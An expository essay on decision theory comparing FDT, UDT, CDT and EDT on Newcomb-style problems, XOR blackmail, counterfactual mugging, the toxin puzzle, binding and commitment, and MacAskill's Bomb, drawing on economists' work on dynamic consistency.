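In Newcomb's problem, changing the decision function's output changes both the act and the forecast, so the agent takes one box. FDT's answer is harder to accept when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent supposes that its decision function returns "take both" when the input is a full box. The predictor would then probably have foreseen this and left the large box empty, so the agent would probably end up with $1,000. FDT therefore takes one box, as the best policy requires. As Schwarz stresses, FDT treats the agent's knowledge that the million is there as irrelevant. What the agent sees only determines which input to ask about.

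People disagree about whether this makes FDT fully updateless, partly because they use the word differently. Arbital defines updateless theories as those that maximise over policies. By that definition, FDT as written is not fully updateless, because it chooses an output only for the current observation. Dai's original theory did the same, and FDT can run into the same trouble with the two copies. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call FDT updateless because it does not condition on the observation. They warn against mistaking its choice of a single act for updating, and for simplicity they treat it as choosing a whole policy.

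The formula is also ambiguous about which probabilities the agent uses to calculate the expected value. An agent that uses its prior will pay Omega after tails. An agent that has already updated its probabilities on the toss will refuse, even though it reasons about the output of its decision function in the same way.

### Separating dependence from updating

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by two independent choices. One is the kind of dependence that counts. An evidential theory conditions on the agent's choice, a causal theory intervenes on it in an ordinary causal model, and a functional theory intervenes on it in a *logical-causal* model, where changing what a program computes changes it everywhere the program runs. The other choice is whether to update. An updating theory evaluates an act a given an observation o, and an updateless theory evaluates a policy π without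 conditioning on any observation. For an evidential theory, the two formulas are

E[ U | a, o ] and E[ U | π ].

The causal and functional theories use do(a) and do(π) in place of a and π. This gives six theories, which behave as follows in three problems.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
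| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent boxes problem, the three theories that update recommend taking both boxes and the other three recommend taking one, so the kind of dependence makes no difference. Updating does not affect the answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both causal theories recommend defecting because a physical change to one program does not change its twin.

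Updateless CDT takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because of how MacDermott and colleagues draw the graph. The problem has only one observation, so choosing a policy should amount to choosing an act. But they place the agent's decision rule upstream of the forecast, as if the rule had been in place when the predictor examined the agent, so intervening on the rule changes the forecast. Someone who thinks the agent settles on its rule only now, with the boxes already filled, would draw the graph differently and get the opposite answer. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal policy-chooser in this same position, which pays a blackmailer who studied its original code.

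Having forecasts depend on the agent's rule also prevents a contradiction. If the predictor simply forecasts whether the agent will take one box and then lets it see the result, an agent that takes one box only when the million is missing will prove every forecast wrong, so the predictor cannot be reliable. Careful versions of the problem therefore have the predictor forecast what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*. The agent's rule determines whether that forecast is correct, whatever the agent ends up seeing.

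### Why choosing a policy is not enough

An agent that updates on what it sees and then chooses the best policy reaches the same answers as ordinary updating. Suppose the agent sees the million and conditions on it. Among the situations that remain, a policy of taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The advantage of the one-box policy was that it made a full box more likely, and conditioning on the full box removes that advantage. The same happens in counterfactual mugging once the agent conditions on tails.

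MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that has conditioned on its observation does better by choosing a policy than by choosing an act. To do what it would have committed itself to doing, an agent has to both choose among policies and stop conditioning on its observation.

An agent that ignored its observation and chose a single act would do worse than one that updated. In the earlier example of the coloured card and the 80% reliable signal, it could only guess red every time or black every time, and would win half the time. Choosing a policy lets an agent use the signal without first updating on it.

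### XOR blackmail

The case known as XOR blackmail shows how the two choices interact. Suppose there is a 1% chance that your house has a termite infestation that will cost you $1,000,000. A predictor knows whether your house is infested and forecasts your behaviour perfectly. The predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: your house is infested, or you would pay if you got the letter. ("XOR" stands for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) The letter explains all this, and paying has no effect on the termites.

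| Policy | Infested (1%) | Not infested (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose $0 | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy by an average of $990. The infestation is equally likely under both policies, and the only difference is that a payer hands over $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the house is sound.

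Suppose the letter has arrived and you follow EDT. If you pay, the house must be sound and you lose $1,000. If you refuse, the house must be infested and you lose $1,000,000. You therefore pay. But if you had expected to reason this way before any letter came, you would have spent up to $990 to be able to commit to refusing.

CDT refuses to pay even after updating on the letter, because the payment can't affect the termites. FDT also refuses. So does updateless EDT, because before you update on the letter, your policy is not evidence about whether the house is infested. EDT therefore makes the mistake of paying only because it both treats the act as evidence and updates on the letter first.

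An EDT agent might reply that, among people who have received the letter, payers have lost much less than refusers. This is true, but payers receive the letter only when their houses are sound (99% of the time), and refusers only when theirs are infested (1% of the time). In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the potential loss is a $150 million scandal with a probability of 0.4%, and the demand is $100 million. A policy of paying then loses $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

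### Supposing that a function had a different output

Under FDT, the agent considers what would happen if its decision function returned something else. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT returns "take one box" on seeing a full box, it could no more return "take both" than 7 + 5 could equal 13. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly intend the agent to suppose something impossible in this way, which philosophers call a counterpossible supposition. CDT doesn't require this, because a person who takes one box could have taken both without any change to mathematics.

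When we suppose something impossible, it is hard to know what else to change along with it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent that does whatever the agent does 80% of the time. If the agent's function had returned something else, that opponent's behaviour would presumably have changed too. It is less clear whether the same holds for an opponent that uses a crude model of the agent, or for a program that performs the same calculation in deliberately obscure code. MacDermott and colleagues add that FDT has an epistemic problem. One could in principle learn what EDT needs to know by watching similar agents, and what CDT needs by assigning acts to such agents at random, but nobody has described an experiment that would show what follows when a function has a different output.

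One reply is that agents don't know their own output until they finish deciding. Someone can know every line of a program without knowing what it will print, and can sensibly ask what each possible output would imply, much as mathematicians draw consequences from a conjecture that may be false. This explains how an agent can suppose different outputs, but not which consequences it should draw from them. If the agent simply treats its output as evidence about everything else, it may face EDT's difficulties again, including how to condition on an event with probability zero.

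Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that uses proofs instead of suppositions. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some policy leads to the outcome, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In the case of the blackmailer who has studied the agent's original code, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent refuses to pay because it can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, but can't prove that paying does. The proof works because the copy the blackmailer studies would refuse as well.

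This procedure can fail when it evaluates some other program. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. One can then prove that it does not return Medium. A conditional statement is true whenever its first half is false, so one can also prove "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3", and the search may select Medium as the best choice.

When the procedure evaluates itself, this can't happen. If it could prove that it would not choose a certain policy, it would conclude that the policy led to the best outcome and choose it, which is a contradiction. The result, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, depends on the consistency of arithmetic. The procedure must also be able to tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general, and it cannot handle outcomes that are merely probable.

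MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding impossible suppositions by using updateless EDT, which needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to differ only on problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, where a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. If the lesion works by influencing the agent's policy, then a policy of smoking is evidence that the agent has the lesion, and updateless EDT may advise against it. FDT advises smoking because the output of the decision function does not cause the lesion. AlephNeil gets the same answer from UDT by dropping the correlation between lesion and choice, arguing that the agent is deciding what its own code should be. One reader thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer looked like cheating.

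For most of the cases discussed so far, the missing theory matters little, because what depends on the agent's policy is part of the story. It matters more when an agent can out-calculate its predictor, which *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) lists as one of five open problems. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can simulate the predictor. The predictor may expect the agent to work out the forecast, treat the contents of the large box as settled and take both boxes, so it leaves the large box empty. An agent using UDT1.1 ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, but not its calculations, which here reveal as much as looking in the box would. In a comment on the same page thirteen years later, Dai judged that at least four of the five problems, including this one, were still open.

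## Does rational choice over time require ignoring what did not happen?

Decades before anyone formulated UDT, economists were arguing about whether a choice should take account of what did not happen, and their cases contain no predictors. They draw a sequence of choices as a *decision tree*, in which squares mark the agent's choices, circles mark chance events, and each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies one branch at every square the agent might reach, so it is a policy for choices made over time. When the agent reaches a square after chance has ruled out some branches, may it still take those branches into account?

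Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) gives the best-known argument that rational choice over time requires ignoring what did not happen. Hammond required that behaviour depend only on the outcomes available, whatever the shape of the decision tree leading to them, and that an agent partway through a tree choose as it would if the tree had started there. He called such behaviour consequentialist, in a sense that has little to do with the moral theory of that name. The relevant part of his requirement is *separability*, the condition that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

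Hammond proved that an agent who behaves like this has preferences that satisfy the *independence axiom*. If you prefer lottery A to lottery B, independence requires you to prefer a chance p of playing A to the same chance of playing B, provided that you get the same thing in both cases if you don't get to play. If the agent's behaviour is also continuous, it must maximise expected utility. Separability therefore excludes many preferences that people really have, even though it sounds like common sense about bygones.

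The usual example is the Allais paradox. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains how Howard Raiffa turned it into a choice in two stages. The agent has an 89% chance of getting a fixed prize, in which case the game ends. Otherwise the agent chooses between A, which is $1 million for certain, and B, which is a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

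| | Fixed prize (89%) | If the game continues (11%) | Plan most people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | $1 million | Choose A or B | A |
| Game 2 | Nothing | Choose A or B | B |

In game 1, planning to take A guarantees $1 million, while planning to take B leaves a 1% risk of getting nothing. In game 2, the agent will probably get nothing either way, and B's 10% chance of $5 million looks better than A's 11% chance of $1 million. But an agent who reaches the choice has the same two options in both games. Separability requires the same choice in both, so anyone with the usual preferences, for A in game 1 and B in game 2, would have to abandon one of the plans.

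### Risk that someone has already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) denied that such people have to abandon anything. An agent who reaches the choice in game 1 has just had an 89% chance of receiving a million. That chance is over, but Machina held that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. The agent can therefore let it affect the choice, taking A in game 1 and B in game 2 as planned.

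His example is a mother with two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. She tosses the coin and one child wins. The other child points out that she prefers a toss to handing the treat over outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because that child has already had a chance.

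Most people think she is right. Yet she has the same options as before the toss, since she can still give the treat to either child or toss again. If only those options mattered, she would have to keep tossing, and nobody would ever get the treat.

A second toss would also make the procedure unfair. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if one child gets another toss whenever it loses the first, its overall chance is three quarters and the other child's is one quarter. Whether the mother's present choice is fair therefore depends on the earlier toss, including the result that did not occur.

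### Putting fairness into the outcome

A defender of separability can reply that this description of the outcomes leaves out fairness. "The winner gets the treat after a fair toss" is one outcome, and "the winner gets it after the mother ignored a toss" is another. Once fairness is part of the outcome, the mother's options after the toss differ from her options before it, so she can honour the toss by considering only what can still happen.

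Bradley and Stefánsson test this reply on a harder case. In it, you can either give a good to Robbie or toss a coin to decide which of two other people gets it, which would leave the recipient slightly worse off. You prefer the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, though, you could avoid this loss by giving the good to Robbie after all. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that having a chance benefited both of the others, including the loser, and that switching to Robbie would take this benefit away. You can therefore expect to honour the toss.

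They allow you to describe your reason in two ways. You can leave the chances out of the outcomes and admit that the past influences you, or you can include the chances and satisfy separability. They think a preference for fairness is rational on either description, but note that including the chances may preserve separability only in form.

That remark reflects a worry that describing outcomes in more detail can make almost any behaviour count as consequentialist. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* discusses an outcome that includes what another player, Barbara, would have done in parts of the game that nobody reached. Under that description, anyone who cares about such things counts as a consequentialist. The paper therefore defines consequentialism relative to a list of what counts as a consequence, which seems right because separability has no content until somebody fixes the list.

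Someone who wants to pay Omega after tails in counterfactual mugging could likewise include past chances in the descriptions of the outcomes. The outcome of paying would then be "being $100 poorer, having had an even chance of $10,000", and the outcome of refusing would be "keeping the $100, having had no such chance". This is closer to the treat case than it looks, because the agent had a chance of the $10,000 only if it would pay after tails, just as the losing child had a real chance only if the mother would have honoured a win.

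But the mother cares about fairness independently of any decision theory. The agent in the mugging cares about money, and a chance that failed gives it none. If it does value having had the chance at more than $100, then paying is the best act given everything it knows, and the conflict disappears because the problem has changed. The policy-level rule also recommends paying any price below $10,000 for an even chance of $10,000. To match that rule at every price, the agent would have to value a failed chance as highly as the prize.

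### When the forecast crosses the branches

Machina's agents have unusual preferences, in which the value of what happens on one branch depends on what happens on others. The agent in the mugging, by contrast, maximises expected money and satisfies independence, and in an ordinary tree its best plan never requires an act that separability forbids. In the mugging, the best plan and separability conflict because Omega makes the payoff on one branch depend on the agent's choice on another.

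After tails, the rest of the tree has two paths, one where the agent loses $100 and one where it loses nothing. An agent that faced only this choice from the start, without Omega, would keep its money, so separability requires keeping it here too. But the best plan, worth $4,950, includes paying, so no agent that prefers more money to less can both satisfy separability and carry out that plan. The same conflict arises for Parfit's hitchhiker, who, once in town, can either pay the fare or keep the money.

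Hammond's theorem does not resolve this conflict. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) still uses finite decision trees, where each path has its own outcome. In the mugging, however, the outcome after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. Adding the forecast to the tree as an earlier chance event does not help, because the event's probability would then depend on the agent's plan.

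Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* states the missing assumption. His standard model requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent does later. In this model, evaluating whole strategies gives the same result as working backwards one choice at a time. A forecast of a later act violates the assumption if the agent treats the act as evidence about the forecast. Separability may still be right in such cases, but its success in ordinary decision trees doesn't show that it is.

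An agent that refuses Omega is not obviously inconsistent, either. Economists call an agent *dynamically consistent* if it carries out the plan it adopted. Lotito adds that a change of plan caused by new information does not count as inconsistent. An agent that planned to pay after tails can't use this exception, because its plan already accounted for learning that the coin had landed tails. But Nesov's agent never made a plan, because it first heard of the deal after the toss. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that consistency concerns only the contingencies an agent itself envisages and plans for, not those a theorist picks out. By that standard, Nesov's agent can refuse without breaking any plan.

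### Foreseeing, binding and resolving

When an agent makes a plan, it may know that it will later want to abandon the plan. Lotito illustrates the possible responses with a 1976 example from Hammond. Someone is thinking of trying an addictive drug. His first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, his second is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue.

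A *myopic* agent takes whatever looks best at each moment, so he starts the drug and never stops. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that he would not stop, rules out any plan he would not carry out, and never starts. If he can bind himself, for instance by having someone lock the supply away after a month, he can try the drug safely. The *resolute* agent, which Edward McClennen described in 1990, can do so without binding himself. He follows the plan he judged best at the start and stops when it requires him to, although by then he would prefer to continue.

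These agents do rather differently when there is a predictor. In the table, the predictor is infallible and the agent hears about Omega's deal before the toss.

| Agent | Drug | Hitchhiker | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Becomes an addict | Left in the desert | Refuses after tails, average gain $0 |
| Sophisticated | Never starts | Left in the desert | Refuses after tails, average gain $0 |
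| Sophisticated and able to bind | Tries it and stops | Rescued, pays | Pays after tails, average gain $4,950 |
| Resolute | Tries it and stops | Rescued, pays | Pays after tails, average gain $4,950 |

Foresight keeps the potential addict out of trouble, but it doesn't help the hitchhiker, because both he and the driver know that he won't pay. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists nevertheless think rationality requires sophistication. If it does, rational hitchhikers who can't bind themselves to pay will be left in the desert.

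Resoluteness also faces a difficulty. If a resolution changes what the agent wants, so that the hitchhiker in town would rather pay as promised than keep the money, he pays for an ordinary reason. If it leaves his wants unchanged, he still needs a reason to follow it. Honouring the coin toss in Bradley and Stefánsson's example avoids this problem. They class it as what Wlodek Rabinowicz calls *wise choice*, in which the agent foresees still having reason to follow the plan when the time comes, as the selfish hitchhiker does not.

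The drug example also makes binding seem easier to justify than it is in the mugging. Spohn thinks an agent should rank its possible future points of view, guarding against inferior ones and seeking superior ones. Forgetting things or being brainwashed leads to an inferior point of view, and becoming better informed leads to a superior one. The would-be addict can reasonably distrust the person he would become. But the agent that gets tails wants exactly what it wanted before, and knows more. An agent that binds itself in advance therefore has no reason to distrust its later judgement, and does so only because Omega rewards agents that are bound.

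### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that distinguishes these responses without involving a prediction of what anyone will do. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have that intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't drink.

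By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make the agent ill. A sophisticated agent foresees that he won't drink it. Kavka thought that nobody can intend to do what he knows he will not do, so this agent can't form the intention and doesn't get the money. Kavka excluded outside incentives that would otherwise work, such as signing away one's house if one fails to drink, along with tricks such as hiring a hypnotist. A resolute agent can form the intention because he will drink, so he gets the money but becomes ill.

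The best outcome would be to form the intention to drink the toxin, collect the million and then not drink it. If Kavka is right, no clear-headed agent can plan to do this. The puzzle is then an unusually pure case of an intention that is useful to have but pointless to carry out.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that you should drink the toxin. He thought that if it is rational to adopt a beneficial disposition or intention, it is also rational to act on it. On his view, you should choose the act that makes your life go best among those compatible with the commitment you sincerely made. Not drinking would make your life go better still, but it isn't compatible with that commitment.

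By 1994 Gauthier had limited this view because he was worried about threats that fail. A threat to retaliate may be worth making because it will probably deter an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, carrying out the threat leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. He concluded that an agent should carry out a plan only while it expects to do better by continuing than it would have done without the plan. The toxin drinker passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. So does the hitchhiker, who would otherwise still be in the desert. An agent that had planned to pay Omega fails the test if the coin lands tails, because it would be $100 better off without the plan.

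Gauthier's limit therefore falls roughly where Demski distinguishes all-upside from mixed-upside cases. It lets him keep the advantages of reliable dispositions for anyone who actually receives those advantages. But he gives up the claim that could have supported paying Omega, which is that acting on the best disposition is always rational.

### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

Defenders of standard decision theory have often treated being unable to bind oneself as bad luck rather than a fault in the theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines the version of this defence that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave in 2004. Their main example is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, with the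 whole apple worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 for her.

Accepting each piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because a single piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself at the start, she could commit to taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that the case shows how useful it is to bind oneself, and that it does not count against standard decision theory.

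Binding would also keep EDT from failing in a case Arntzenius published in 2008. The Yankees, who have a 90% chance of winning each game, play the Red Sox ten times. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

If an EDT agent is told that it will win, it bets on the Red Sox because it would rather win $2 than $1. If it is told that it will lose, it still bets on the Red Sox because it would rather lose $1 than $2. Over the series, it should expect to win once, lose nine times and end up $7 down. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and should expect to end up $7 ahead. An EDT agent that could commit to its bets before hearing the predictor would also bet on the Yankees.

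Meacham objects that this defence addresses a different decision problem, because an agent who can bind itself has more options. Eve would avoid disaster if she could bind herself, but she can't, and the theory still leads her to it. Omniscience would also help her, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice because it wouldn't harm an omniscient agent.

He grants that the defence would work if no rule could help an agent who lacked the power to bind itself. But he constructs one that does. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its current utilities and the acts available. Cohesive decision theory scores each comprehensive strategy CS by

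Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ),

where the wᵢ are the possible worlds, ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities. The colon can stand for either a causal or an evidential way of supposing that the agent follows CS. The agent then performs the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to its present problem.

This is policy-level evaluation, which Meacham reached without discussing programs or copies. On this theory, agents should in effect do what they would have bound themselves to do, even if they made no plan and have no special willpower. In Satan's apple, the theory permits but does not require Eve to stop at some point.

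Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, since that is the rule in dispute. The reply is fair, but it leaves him without a general argument for using initial credences. He argues instead that cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This support is strong for Satan's apple but weak for counterfactual mugging, where many people's first intuition is to refuse to pay.

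Meacham concedes that his rule, cohesive decision theory, has some counterintuitive results, including one that involves no predictor. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that if she goes, she will probably drink. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so she should go according to cohesive decision theory, which evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it through. A sophisticated agent would stay at home because she expects that she would probably drink.

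### A commitment that nobody made

Defenders of paying Omega often argue that the agent should pay even without a contract, because one would have been worth signing before the toss. This argument needs a further principle, and the obvious one, that an agent should always do what it would have been good to commit to doing, is false.

Suppose you didn't insure your house last year, and it didn't burn down. Insuring it would have been prudent, but you have no reason to send an insurance company last year's premium now. Even if it would have been prudent to commit to a payment, that alone can't be a reason to make the payment.

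Omega differs from the insurance company in that it would have given the $10,000 to an agent disposed to pay, even without a contract. The insurer would have given you nothing just for being someone who sends premiums afterwards. So the argument depends on the link between the agent's disposition and the prize, not on a contract. Someone who accepts that this link gives a reason to pay already accepts policy-level evaluation, while someone who rejects it will say that the prize belongs to a situation that can no longer occur and that the missed contract changes nothing.

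The appeal to commitment is more persuasive in the hitchhiker and transparent-box cases, where an agent that acts as if it had committed itself finds that it has been treated as a committed agent. In the mugging case, an agent that refuses to pay after the coin lands tails learns only that it was never committed, which is good news from its present point of view.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

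Another, forward-looking argument imagines an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure and expects to meet predictors in future. The agent compares procedures by the value it now expects from running each. If it will meet Omega once, a procedure that pays after tails is worth $4,950 more than one that refuses, so it installs the one that pays. Even a CDT agent would do this, because the rewrite affects any forecast that someone makes later. Defenders of policy-level evaluation infer that highly capable agents would turn themselves into policy-choosers, whatever theory they started with.

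The inference goes too far, because the agent decides what to install using its beliefs at the time. Suppose the blackmailer from Soares and Fallenstein's example reads the trading program's code at noon to forecast its response, the program rewrites itself at one o'clock, and the virus and the demand arrive at two. At one o'clock, a CDT program that knows all this treats the noon forecast as settled, so it will install a procedure that refuses blackmailers who read its code from one o'clock onwards and pays those who read it earlier. An agent that already knows a particular coin has landed tails will make a similar exception for any request based on that toss.

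Another objection, which applies even when the forecasts are still to come, is that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In Derek Parfit's classic example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this rational irrationality and used the distinction against Gauthier. If Parfit is right, the rewriting argument shows which agent it is good to be, but not whether that agent acts rationally when it hands over the $100.

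Defenders of policy-level evaluation answer that the charge of irrationality is circular. It assumes the situation-level standard, by which paying is irrational because refusing has the higher expected value given what the agent now knows. But the defenders can't establish their own verdict by pointing out that paying belongs to the best policy, since this assumes the policy-level standard. Each side can derive its verdict from its own standard, but this gives the other side no reason to change its view.

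Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, tests a decision rule by its own standard rather than by a rival's. He asks whether the rule is *self-recommending*, meaning that it ranks following itself among the best strategies. He considers only agents who expect to update properly, keep the same utilities and almost certainly follow the rule. EDT fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because, before seeing the boxes, an EDT agent expects to do better by following a rule that always takes one box. CDT fails in Satan's apple. Cohesive decision theory passes in such cases, though Meacham is cautious about this claim because the test was designed for rules that use only current credences and utilities.

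Failing the test is embarrassing, but it is not a contradiction. A situation-level theory ranks acts, and rewriting oneself is an act. The theory can rank "become an agent who pays" first today and "pay" last tomorrow, as Parfit's man can rank taking the drug above everything he will do under its influence. Policy-choosers can fail the test too. They would have reason to abandon policy-level evaluation if some being gave a million dollars to anyone who did. They can reply that this being rewards a method of choosing, whereas Omega cares only about what the agent would do. That difference is real and makes self-recommendation a point in their favour, but it does not show that paying after tails is rational.

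### Commitment theory

A proposal from 2026 tries to end the dispute by having decision theory study which choices are rational, and a separate *commitment theory* study how an agent should bind its future self. The agent makes one very general commitment now, which is always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. An agent that has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer, pays the driver and pays Omega. It behaves as FDT recommends, at least when FDT uses the prior. But it may agree with Parfit that some of these acts are irrational, and do them out of loyalty to its earlier self.

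This has the advantage of removing the argument over the word "rational" and making even the fatal choice in Bomb understandable as keeping a commitment. It also separates the question of whether to look back from the disagreement between CDT and EDT.

It is less clear whether people can make such a commitment just by deciding to. The proposal's example is someone who resolves at night to get up early and then does so without wanting to, and ordinary resolutions like this do sometimes work. But the toxin puzzle is about this ability, and Kavka doubted that anyone has it when they can see that they will have no reason to follow through. Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding": having an extra option that settles what happens later, and having the willpower to carry out a plan. A contract provides the extra option, but the general commitment depends on willpower, and the proposal treats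 it as an empirical question whether anyone's willpower would hold when life was at stake.

The proposal also describes the general commitment as good by definition, but this is true only of the part that covers future tosses and forecasts. Suppose you know that a coin landed tails yesterday, and that Omega will ask you for $100 tomorrow because of it. A commitment that covers tomorrow's request will cost you $100 and gain you nothing. The same commitment with an exception for this one toss is $100 better, judged by everything you know when you make it. Extending the commitment to past tosses requires a reason to judge it from a time before you knew the result, and the refuser was already asking for that reason.

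An agent blackmailed the moment it comes into existence has no earlier time at which to commit itself to refusing. Suppose the blackmailer studies the trading program's code before anyone runs it, and the first thing the program ever observes is his demand, with the virus already released. Committing to refuse now cannot cause a different forecast and would only add to the program's losses. Meacham makes a similar point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. A CDT agent with unlimited power to bind itself still takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

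Commitment theory sets such cases aside for humans, on the ground that nobody has been predicting them accurately enough since before they could commit themselves. That is probably true of people, but it is not true of a program whose code someone can read before it runs. A defender of refusing could appeal to the program's designer, who would certainly have wanted it to refuse, but the program need not share the designer's wishes. Cohesive decision theory needs neither a designer nor an earlier commitment, because it scores strategies by initial credences, which Meacham suggests might be those an agent ought to have without any evidence. On that reading, the program should refuse because of credences it has never held.

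## Is it a reason to accept a known loss that you live mostly in other situations?

Some people defend accepting a known loss without appealing to any commitment. They argue that the agent would hardly ever end up in the situation where it takes the loss, so that one situation should not decide what it does. In an online dispute about such a case, a defender of UDT told another person who favoured accepting the loss, "You live mostly in different situations, not this one." The idea is that an agent should treat a bad situation as a sensible person treats a bad day, putting up with it for the sake of a good year.

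Step by step, the argument is:

1. An agent's decision procedure settles what it does in every situation where something runs or predicts that procedure.
2. The situation the agent is in has a tiny share of the total *measure*, which is the weight that each situation gets.
3. An agent should judge a choice by its effects across all the situations, weighted by their measure.
4. So an agent can have good reason to accept a loss in its present situation, if the same choice brings gains in the others.

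Suppose the present situation makes up a share m of all situations, and a choice loses L here but gains G in every other one. The choice is worth making across all of them if (1 − m) × G is greater than m × L. If m is one in a thousand, gaining $1 in every other situation justifies any loss under $999 here.

Other situations give the agent a reason to accept a known loss only if the choice that causes the loss also produces gains in them. If they turn out the same whatever the agent does here, they add the same amount to both options, so their number doesn't matter.

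### What "mostly" could mean

"Mostly" could refer to how often agents of this kind end up in the situation, how much of the agent's existence is there, or how much of the decision's effect falls there. In counterfactual mugging, these differ. Omega asks for money when the coin lands tails, so a payer faces the loss after half of all tosses. Nesov stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of reality, so if those branches exist, nearly all of the agent's existence is in branches where it loses money. But the decision affects $10,000 after heads and only $100 after tails, so 99% of the money at stake is in the heads case. UDT recommends paying, and the reason can't be that the agent lives mostly in other situations.

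Saying that an agent "lives" mostly in other situations suggests that those situations exist. This reading would make the argument most attractive, because the gains in those situations would then be the agent's own. But if only one situation is real, the agent lives entirely in that one, however unlikely it was beforehand.

FDT and UDT rely on the reading about effects, which doesn't depend on which situation anyone lives in. An agent might spend its whole life in one situation and still affect mostly what happens in others. A CDT agent will deny that its choice has any effects in unrealised situations. Among people who defend accepting the loss, the most popular reading is about how often agents end up in a situation, and the next case tests that reading.

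### MacAskill's Bomb

The most disputed case comes from the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking Left means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She made only one mistake in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict you again.

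Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as dying. Under situation-level evaluation, Left costs D and Right costs $100, so you should take Right if D is more than $100. To compare policies, assume that the predictor predicts what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left, and that you take Left if it is empty.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If she is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected cost |
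|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, lose nothing | Bomb, die | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Bomb, pay $100 | No bomb, lose nothing | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. For someone who values their life at $10 million, the risk of death under the Left policy has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. FDT therefore recommends Left, even when the agent can see the bomb, while CDT and EDT recommend Right.

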